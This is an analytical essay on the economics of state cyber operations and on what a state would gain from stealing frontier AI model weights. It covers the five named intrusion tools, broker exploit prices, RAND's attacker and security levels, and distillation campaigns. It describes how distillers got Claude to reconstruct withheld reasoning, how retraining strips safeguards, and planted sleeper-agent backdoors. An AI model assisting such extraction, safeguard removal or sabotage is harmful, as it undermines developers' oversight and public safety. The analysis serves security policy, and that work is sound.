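| fast16 | Engineers simulating nuclear explosions, probably in Iran | False results that would delay a weapon | The engineers' own checks | Knowledge of particular versions of two simulation programs and of weapons physics | Unknown; built in 2005, described in 2026 | A search of old malware, helped by a leaked NSA list |
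| Stuxnet | Natanz enrichment plant | Broken centrifuges with no visible cause | An air gap and the plant's protection system | Knowledge of the plant, and probably a test cascade | At least two and a half years | Crashing computers in Iran |
| Equation Group's firmware module | A few of the group's most valuable victims | Access that survives erasing the disk | Victims who reinstall Windows | Undocumented details of many hard drives | About 14 years for the group, probably four or more for the module | By accident, on a computer that other spies had also infected |
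| FORCEDENTRY | Activists, journalists and others whom NSO's customers chose | The contents of their phones | iPhone sandboxes, including BlastDoor | Skill in writing exploits | About seven months | Files left in a Saudi activist's phone backup |
| Operation Triangulation | Kaspersky staff and others not publicly identified | Messages, recordings and passwords | Up-to-date iPhones, including a protection in the chip | Knowledge of hidden chip registers | About four years | Unusual traffic on Kaspersky's Wi-Fi |

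The times are approximate, because the first use of a tool may have left no trace.

### What money could not easily buy

Zero-days were seldom the hardest part of these operations. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet contained only one of the four zero-days that made it famous, and the Equation Group's best platform reached the kernel through a publicly known flaw. In every case except FORCEDENTRY, the attackers needed detailed knowledge of something that few outsiders understood.

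The fast16 developers knew the software and physics of weapons simulations to a degree that Symantec calls "very unusual in 2005".

Stuxnet's developers had to learn a system that was quite new. Langner thinks Iran worked out its method of controlling the pressure in each stage of a cascade between 2003 and 2006, and that it probably did not get the method from A. Q. Khan's network. Code that attacked this system was on VirusTotal by November 2007. If Langner's dates are right, the attackers learned an Iranian design and prepared an attack on it within five years at most, and possibly within two. The software on the operators' screens also appears to have been written for Natanz, so the attackers probably could not get a copy from a foreign supplier. In 2008 Iran released press photographs of President Ahmadinejad in the control room, with a screen behind him showing that two centrifuges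 had been shut off, but these came too late to help with the valve attack.

The developers of Operation Triangulation needed to understand Apple's hidden registers, and they needed different settings for each of five chip generations just to start using them. Kaspersky thought the developers could easily have found one of the undocumented commands by experiment, but not how to use a second group of registers. The exploit's checksum later proved easier to work out than Kaspersky had thought, but it is still unknown how the attackers found the registers.

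FORCEDENTRY is different because the source code of the vulnerable image decoder was public. NSO needed unusually skilled people to exploit the flaw, and a company can hire such people.

This kind of knowledge is hard to buy because it has few buyers. An iPhone exploit works against hundreds of millions of phones, so many governments will pay for it, and researchers have a reason to look for one before anyone asks. The layout of the valves at Natanz is useful against only one plant. A state that wants it has to recruit someone who knows it, steal documents or study the equipment. That takes an intelligence service and often years of work, and a larger budget can only partly speed it up.

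Secrecy also made these operations expensive. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that spent on the valve attack and its test cascade. Langner concludes that attackers who did not mind being noticed could sabotage industrial equipment without a state's resources. If he is right, Stuxnet's cost is better evidence of what secret sabotage costs than of what sabotage costs in general.

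Even so, precise physical damage seems to be expensive. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, published in International Security, Slayton used Stuxnet to test the common view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. According to a summary of her work from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. Sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage, according to the same summary.

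### What brokers pay for phone exploits

Phone exploits have something closer to a market price. 9to5Mac reports that brokers buy them from researchers and resell them, usually to government agencies or their contractors. Some brokers publish the prices they offer.

| Buyer | Date | Highest published offer | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | 2019 | $3 million | Full exploit chains for iPhones or Android phones |
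| Zerodium | By September 2023 | $2.5 million | Its most valuable exploits |
| Operation Zero | September 2023 | $20 million | Top-tier exploits for iPhones and Android phones |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $9 million | Zero-click chains delivered by text message |
| Apple | October 2025 | $2 million, or more than double that with bonuses | Chains comparable to commercial spyware, reported to Apple |

The figures for 2019 and 2024 come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Crowdfense's highest offer tripled in about five years, or roughly 25 per cent a year, although the two offers are not for exactly the same product. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists Crowdfense's 2024 offers for other exploits: $5 million to $7 million for iPhones, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for iMessage or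 WhatsApp, and up to $3.5 million for Safari.

The Russian broker Operation Zero offered far more than its competitors. It said it had raised its prices because of high demand and that the end user was a country outside NATO (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed, SecurityWeek reported. Zelenyuk had an interest in making his own offer look normal, but Crowdfense did publish much higher prices the following year.

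These lists show the most a broker says it will pay, and a seller may get much less, as Peter Williams of Trenchant did. What he was selling may explain part of the difference. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes a flaw, a single exploit technique, a complete chain and actual access to a target, and argues that each has a different price. The highest published offers are for complete chains.

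Software makers generally pay less than brokers for the same discoveries. Google paid researchers about $17 million in 2025 for all the flaws they reported, according to ForkLog. Operation Zero has offered more than that for a single exploit chain. Brokers can pay more because they sell an exclusive secret, whereas software makers buy reports in order to fix the flaws. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an announcement in which Apple described its $2 million award as the largest it knew of in any such programme.

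Even the brokers' prices are small for a state with a large intelligence service. Crowdfense's $9 million is less than a sixth of what NSO, a private company, spent on research in 2024. A government that wants to get into one person's phone can therefore afford to buy a way in, even without skilled developers of its own. No published price list offers a ready-made way into an enrichment plant.

### A rule for when to spend

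Suppose a state is deciding whether to use a top-tier tool on a particular target. A simple rule, which is an illustration and not a formula that any agency is known to use, is to spend the tool when

p × V > C + q × L.

V is what success against the target is worth to the state. C is the cost of the tool, and q is the chance that using the tool will expose it. L is what the state loses if that happens, which covers the exploit, the method behind it and the secrecy of other operations that depend on the same tool.

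The variable p is how much the tool raises the chance of success over the next cheaper method. If a deceptive email would work 40 per cent of the time and the tool 70 per cent, p is 0.3. This is the easiest term to overlook, but even an extremely valuable target may not justify a top-tier tool if an ordinary one would probably succeed.

With invented figures of p = 0.3, C = $20 million, q = 0.5 and L = $60 million, the right-hand side is 20 + 0.5 × 60, or $50 million. Dividing by 0.3 gives about $167 million, so the state should use the tool only if success is worth more than that. Changing the figures shows which factors matter most.

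| Situation | p | C ($ million) | q | L ($ million) | V must exceed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 167 |
| The state already has the tool | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| It has the tool, but the target is likely to notice | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 60 | 180 |
| A cheaper method is nearly as good | 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 1,000 |
| The state rents the tool | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

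Operation Triangulation resembles the third row if the attackers had first built their exploits to use against other people and only later turned them on Kaspersky. By these figures, attacking a watchful target with an existing tool requires a more valuable target than building a new tool for a less watchful one. Pegasus resembles the last row because NSO, rather than its customers, bore most of the potential loss.

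The rule treats the tool's future usefulness as part of L and ignores timing, which Axelrod and Iliev's model covers. Ellis similarly describes an exploit's value as the expected payoff to a particular buyer minus the costs of finding, maintaining and possibly exposing it. He adds that AI is speeding up both sides of that calculation.

V is the hardest quantity to estimate because a delay to a nuclear programme has no market price. Slayton judged that the people behind Stuxnet probably saw its benefits as about a hundred times its costs, so the costs are unlikely to have worried them much. If V were $2 billion in the first example, the left-hand side would be $600 million and the right-hand side $50 million. The tool would then be worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. For targets that valuable, the state's main concern is whether something cheaper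 would work equally well.

We can infer only a little about V from a known operation. The attackers presumably believed that the left-hand side was larger, but outsiders do not know their p, q or L, and officials may have misjudged all three. The attack on Natanz is reasonable evidence that its sponsors valued the target very highly, because they had to build so much for that site alone.

### What the public record leaves out

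All five operations are known because someone found them, and several of those discoveries depended on luck. Researchers might still not know about fast16 if nobody had leaked the NSA's list. SentinelOne thinks some of the most important tools may still be in malware collections, filed as old curiosities because nobody has the context to recognise them.

The public record also over-represents operations that are easier to discover. If states ran 80 careful operations, each with a 5 per cent chance of being found, and 20 careless ones, each with a 50 per cent chance, researchers would find on average four careful operations and ten careless ones. Careless operations would then make up about 70 per cent of the public record but only 20 per cent of all operations. These figures are invented too, but any difference in the chance of discovery will skew the record in the same direction.

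The known cases therefore probably overstate how many computers such operations infect and understate how long they last, since the tools that have lasted longest include some that nobody has found. The record also depends on who the victims are. Kaspersky's staff could investigate their own phones, and the Saudi activist could turn to Citizen Lab. A defence ministry that found a similar implant might tell only its allies and leave it in place for a while to watch the attackers.

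The five cases therefore set a minimum for estimates of what states will spend. They show that states have built tools of this quality and accepted this much risk, but not how often states do so or whether they have ever gone further.

Some of the gaps may close. In July 2026 SentinelOne said it had turned the fast16 investigation into a test of whether AI models could carry out the whole analysis on their own. If they can do that reliably, researchers could re-examine large numbers of old samples and may find more operations like fast16.

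### Why so few Russian and Chinese cases

In four of the five cases, the evidence points to the United States or its allies, though with widely varying confidence. FORCEDENTRY came from an Israeli company with many government customers. Little documentation exists of Russian and Chinese tools of this quality, but in 2020, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over Triton, malware that had attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

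One possible reason is that Russia and China choose not to build or use such tools. This is hard to believe of Russia, given the prices offered by Operation Zero, a broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The advertisement does not prove that anyone paid $20 million, but the broker would have had little reason to make the offer if none of its potential customers wanted the product.

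More likely, these states often have no need for their best tools. The Chinese army could keep stealing from American companies through flaws their victims had not patched, so p was close to zero. Exploits developed elsewhere also reduce the need. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) lists customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, among the users Google found for this iPhone kit, along with the suspected Russian group that had earlier used Coruna against Ukrainians. DarkSword was still a powerful kit, since attackers had used three of its six flaws before Apple patched them, according to The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026).

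The use of a second-hand kit is weak evidence about what else Russia has. The group put DarkSword on hacked websites, where any visitor or researcher might come across it. A state that also had its own secret exploit chain would have good reason to keep it out of such an operation.

The second possibility is concealment, which is hard to test because successful concealment leaves no evidence. It has some indirect support. The Equation Group escaped public notice for about 14 years, and doing so did not require skills that only Americans could have. The NSA's list of drivers also suggests that intelligence agencies know of foreign tools that have not been made public. But the list is old, and most of its entries are only file names, which do not show how good the tools were.

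The third possibility is that the record reflects who investigates and what they choose to publish. Kaspersky, a Russian company that had many customers in countries American agencies spy on, exposed both the Equation Group and Operation Triangulation. Manufacturers often disclose little. In February 2026 Apple patched a flaw that had been in its software since 2007 and said someone had used it in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people. It did not name the attackers or say how many people they had targeted, according to HNGN's *Apple iPhone Spyware Warning* (2026). The flaw and two related ones later turned out to be the three zero-days in DarkSword, but several groups used that kit, so the match does not identify the attackers Apple meant. A Russian or Chinese operation could easily be among the many cases that nobody has publicly attributed.

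American companies did much of the published analysis of Stuxnet and fast16, even though both tools probably came from their own government or its allies. They have at least as much reason to expose a Russian or Chinese tool, and their customers include many of the organisations that those states most want to spy on. If Russia and China regularly used top-tier tools against those customers, some of the tools should have become public by now. Rare use or good concealment is therefore more likely than publishers staying silent out of loyalty, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which.

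## How much a state would gain by stealing frontier model weights

Stolen weights have no market price, so an estimate of V, the value of success in the spending rule, has to start from what a state could do with them. It could run a model that took a company years to develop, without the company's safeguards or monitoring. But the advantage fades within months, and a state has several cheaper ways to get something similar.

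### What the file gives its owner

Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, enormous amounts of data and research into better methods. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of all three. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Both models date from 2023 and Nevo said costs were rising rapidly, so a 2026 frontier model probably cost far more.

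The thief also escapes the company's control. The company can monitor requests sent to models on its servers and ban customers' accounts. It trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that with a little more training.

For an intelligence agency, secrecy may matter as much as either of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American company that makes Claude, describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations, from researching targets to rebuilding its malware whenever security software detected it. Because the group worked through Anthropic's service, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations the group was targeting and disrupt the operation. A group running its own copy of the model would not have exposed its work to Anthropic.

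Ordinary models are easy to use without stealing their weights. The Russian group used one that way, and criminals described in the same report took an access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks. A state has fewer alternatives to stealing the weights if it wants cyber abilities that a model's maker restricts. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes restrictions on the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

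The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from before mid-2025, argues that China would gain most from stealing models that companies have not yet released, because they are more advanced than any on sale and some help to build the next generation.

### How quickly the value fades

A stolen model is worth only as much to a state as its lead over the models the state could get without stealing. The obvious alternative is an open model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones.

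A simple calculation shows what this does to V. Let v be what the stolen model is worth to the state in a month when its lead is complete, and let g be the number of months until open models catch up. If the lead shrinks steadily to nothing, its average value over that time is half of v, so

V = v × g ÷ 2.

If v is $100 million, an invented figure, and the gap is four months, V is 100 × 4 ÷ 2, or $200 million. That is more than the $167 million the state needed in the first example of the spending rule.

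| Situation | Months until open models catch up | V ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model on the day of its release | 4 | 200 |
| One copy, taken two months before release | 6 | 300 |
| One copy of a restricted model that open models take a year to match | 12 | 600 |
| A year of access to each new model as the company finishes it | 4 after access ends | 1,400 |

The last row is the full $100 million a month for 12 months, plus a final $200 million as the lead runs out. On these figures, lasting access to a company is worth seven times as much as one copy of the weights. A state would therefore have good reason to stay undetected even after it had copied them. The operators of Triangulation stayed undetected for about four years.

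The pace of research also suggests that the lead from stolen weights would shrink quickly. A RAND study from 2026 reports that better methods give roughly a threefold gain in effective computing power each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. The combined growth is fifteenfold a year, or about two and a half times every four months. Four months after its theft, a model that had matched the best would have about 40 per cent of the effective training power of the newest one, though its abilities would not fall behind in the same proportion.

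When an interviewer asked Nevo whether newer models limit the value of stolen ones, he said it depends on the purpose. He said newer models matter in economic or strategic competition, though he thought a theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. An advantage that long is hard to reconcile with a four-month gap, even for a state with no AI industry, since it can download the open models too. His stronger point is that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

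What a state makes with a stolen model may also remain useful after the model is out of date. If a state used the model for four months to find zero-days, some of the resulting exploits could work for years, since those in RAND's earlier study lasted 6.9 years on average. However, the company that trained the model can use it to find the same flaws and report them, which would shorten the exploits' useful life.

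### What it takes to run a stolen model

A state also needs chips to run the model, and American export controls limit what China can buy. How much that limit matters depends on how many people would use the model. Nevo put the cost of running a large language model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At that price, a hacking unit that used a billion tokens a day would spend at most $5,000 a day, while a national service that used 10 trillion would spend up to $50 million. His figure dates from the time of GPT-4, and newer models may cost more to run, but the ratio between the two would be similar.

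The shortage of chips therefore reduces the commercial value of stolen weights much more than their value for espionage. The Cipher Brief suggests that a Chinese company could get around even the commercial limit by using the large stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones that need fewer chips.

### Distillation instead of theft

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models. Distillation can also copy some of the abilities of a competitor's model without a break-in, because it only requires sending the model many questions and training on the answers.

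In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that distillers strongly prefer the newest model.

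Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers and named seven Chinese companies. It published totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
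| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages are rough, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume the activity lasted all three months. The total is about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February figure, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

The distillers especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning and instead sends a reference that its servers can use to look it up. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek used the same method. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would work. A company that had the weights would not need these methods, because it could read the reasoning on its own machines.

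OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February letter to the House of Representatives' China committee, citing "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways round its access restrictions. On 30 September, OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for that link.

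The US government took up the accusations in April, when a White House memorandum accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before, which would authorise sanctions against those responsible. The bill's name could easily be taken to mean stolen weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) went further, describing foreigners "cracking into" American networks. But distillers mostly use accounts, often fraudulent ones, and receive a model's answers rather than its weights.

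In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not say that the government ordered the campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

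The advisory's published dates also cannot all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was on sale until the second half of that year. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February cases with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and shared infrastructure, and that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has commercial reasons to object to being copied, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. Still, two competing companies and three agencies have made broadly the same accusation, and the general claim of large-scale distillation is better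 supported than any specific figure.

### How much distillation takes off the value

The April memorandum said that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner. But Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model gained general reasoning ability that could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. The original's safeguards did not carry over. So distillation, like theft, can give a state a capable model without safeguards.

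In the spending rule, the state should count only the benefit the weights would add to what it already has. If distillation already gave it three-quarters of the benefit of a newly released model, V in the first row of the earlier table would fall from $200 million to $50 million, below the $100 million needed even by a state that already has a suitable tool. The restricted model would still be worth the full $600 million if distillers cannot reach it. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against the Mythos models. Zhipu did try to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

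Distillation also affects how much a state would gain by stealing weights. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Several of the strongest open models come from the companies Anthropic accuses, so if the claim is right, distillation is one reason that open models are only about four months behind the frontier. Better defences against distillation would then widen the gap and make the weights more valuable to steal.

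### Stolen methods and hired staff

Stolen weights give a state one finished model, whereas the methods used to build it help with every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND study that supplied the growth rates above, examines how a company might protect this knowledge. It illustrates the value of such knowledge with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A state that had learned this method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a model it could use at once.

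Methods are also harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. The study lists 44 ways to steal or leak them. Experts in its workshop rated leaks through people as highly feasible for all five of RAND's attacker categories, from the least capable to the strongest states. Some of the most important ideas are simple enough to learn from an overheard phone call. The ratings are the opinions of 20 specialists consulted in 2025, since nobody has counted actual leaks.

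A state can obtain much of the same knowledge legally by hiring people who have worked at a frontier company. They cannot reproduce a model's weights from memory, but they know which experiments failed, so their new employer can avoid repeating them.

Stealing model weights or training methods helps a state only if it can use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is worth little without enough chips, data and engineers. It may also lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently, though some methods stay useful for years. China has large AI companies and might therefore gain more from the methods, while a state with a good intelligence service but no AI industry would gain more from the weights. China could also want both, because weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

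### Sabotage of a rival's training

A state might also break into an AI company to damage its work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would not let a rival build an AI system that could dominate them. They expect a deterrent like that of nuclear weapons, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state seeking such dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals could start by spying, then secretly tamper with the training, and then openly attack data centres or their power supplies, with physical weapons as a last resort.

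The secret stage has precedents in fast16 and Stuxnet. Training runs often go badly for ordinary reasons, so researchers whose new model performed poorly might blame their data or methods, as engineers misled by fast16 could have blamed their designs. But AI companies test their models constantly and can compare them with earlier ones, so they would probably notice a large loss of ability quickly, even if they could not explain it.

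The attacker could instead leave the model's abilities intact and add a hidden behaviour. The Cipher Brief cites an experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed evaluations and later behaved maliciously. It warns that China could try something similar on systems meant for the American military or critical infrastructure. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says companies may spend too little on preventing this because a weakness that a foreign state plants for use in a future war does not hurt their profits in peacetime. The essay proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from modification and sabotage as well as theft.

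A state that already has access to an AI company's systems has reason to copy every new model for as long as the access lasts, and sabotage may lead to an investigation that ends it. Delaying one company also does little if its competitors are only months behind. Sabotage makes most sense for a state that has fallen too far behind to benefit from copying, or one that thinks a particular project is about to succeed. No known incident at an AI company involved a state sabotaging a model's training.

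### Known thefts and attempts

Few thefts from AI companies are publicly known. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its AI systems. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

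In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The espionage charge concerns intent to benefit a foreign government, so the verdict does not show that China's government directed him.

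Weights have also leaked without a break-in. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online, where a state could get them without stealing them.

Neither these cases nor the distillation campaigns show a state trying to copy a frontier model's weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs the defence and energy departments, the intelligence chief and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. That passage suggests sharing intelligence, vetting staff and making data centres safer, which would help against theft of weights, but the only form of attack it names is distillation.

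The lack of a public case of a state stealing frontier weights is weak evidence that none has tried. A company may not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place, and if it does notice, it may tell only the government. Triangulation and the Equation Group both went undetected for years, and frontier models have had obvious strategic value for only a few years. Distillation and intrusions into office systems are much easier to detect than a careful theft, so the public record would probably look much the same whether or not a state had made a few serious attempts.

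### Compared with the nuclear targets

The sponsors of Stuxnet had few other ways to slow Iran's enrichment programme short of an air strike, and avoiding a war can justify spending almost any amount on software. A state that wants a strong AI model can get one without stealing it, by distilling one, downloading an open one or hiring people to help build it. Several American companies also have models close to the best, so a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences, whereas the sponsors of Stuxnet had to attack a particular site, Natanz.

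A state could find a model worth stealing even if it soon became outdated. Stuxnet probably caused only some months of disruption, and its sponsors still accepted the expense and the risk of exposure. Stealing weights may also be less risky than sabotaging machinery, because a thief can leave after succeeding once, while Stuxnet had to stay in the plant for months and repeat its attacks.

A newly released model is therefore probably worth much less to a capable state than a delay to an enemy's nuclear programme. On the invented figures above, a restricted model that finds zero-days, or lasting access to everything a company develops, could justify using a top-tier tool, although the value of either would be uncertain. The closest equivalent to Natanz would be a project that a rival government believed was about to produce the dominant system that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. That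 government would care more about stopping the project than about stealing the weights, and it might value success as highly as Stuxnet's sponsors did.

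## Whether stealing model weights would require such tools

In the spending rule, p is how much a top-tier tool would add to a state's chance of stealing model weights. It depends mainly on how well AI companies protect the weights. If a deceptive email or a bribed employee would probably be enough to steal them, p is close to zero.

### RAND's categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the source of much of the vocabulary for this question. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted operations into five categories of operational capacity (OC).

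| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
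| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders count as OC3 despite having far less money, because a senior researcher already has access that an outsider would have to gain. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers only a handful of operations.

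The five cases do not all belong in the top category, OC5. If Langner is right that Stuxnet's developers had a working test cascade, their operation fits OC5. NSO's research unit, with 140 people and about $50 million a year, falls between OC4 and OC5.

RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from stolen passwords to attacks through suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed with each method.

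| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using flaws that the victim has not patched | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Having zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
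| Breaking into protected hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

An OC5 operation has a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding with 20 of the 38 methods. An OC3 operation has a better than 60 per cent chance with 13.

For these estimates, RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, plus any particular defence the method was meant to beat, such as an air gap. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker did not obtain them. The figures only summarise expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

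RAND counts eight methods that only OC4 and OC5 operations could plausibly use, although its own table shows nine. They include planting a recruit in the company, evading physical access controls and inferring secrets from a machine's electrical emissions. None of these methods is a zero-day exploit. By RAND's estimates, the strongest states have a larger supply of zero-days than criminals do, but their advantage is even greater in what their people can do on the ground.

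### The five security levels

RAND (2024) defined a security level (SL) for each category of attacker. An SL3 system can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and an SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. An SL5 system could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

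RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### A rough estimate of p

RAND's figures describe single steps of an attack, so they allow only a rough guess at p. At a company with basic security, a criminal group already has a better than 80 per cent chance of deceiving staff in a useful way, so a better tool can add less than 20 percentage points. The attacker's capability matters more when the network is air-gapped. The midpoints of RAND's estimates for reaching such a network are 30 per cent for OC4 and 70 per cent for OC5, a difference of 40 percentage points. Some of that advantage comes from people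 and money, so the tools alone probably add less.

Better security raises p only up to a point, because eventually the top-tier tool fails too. The next table uses invented chances of success for a state that already has the tool. As in the earlier examples, q is 0.5 and L is $60 million, so V must exceed $30 million divided by p.

| The company's security | Cheaper method succeeds | Top-tier tool succeeds | p | V must exceed ($ million) |
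|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 90% | 0.05 | 600 |
| Stops most criminals and insiders | 20% | 60% | 0.4 | 75 |
| Stops most state operations | 5% | 15% | 0.1 | 300 |

The earlier calculation used an invented value of $200 million for one copy of a newly released model, which would justify using the tool only against the company in the middle row. Lasting access to each new model, valued at $1.4 billion, would justify using it against all three.

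A company that improves its security from basic to good therefore becomes harder to steal from, since the best available method now works 60 per cent of the time instead of 90. It is also more likely to be attacked with top-tier tools, because simpler methods no longer work.

### What the companies say about their own security

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy on its ASL-3 security standard, which covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but "not novel attack chains". FORCEDENTRY and Operation Triangulation both used novel chains. In the same policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against thieves working for states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

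Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, lists goals that the company may revise. Anthropic hopes its current protections will keep the weights safe from "most attackers", but says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. It removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, so its defences may be better than the published description suggests.

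In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security, mostly to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity. It had given less attention to physical security. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

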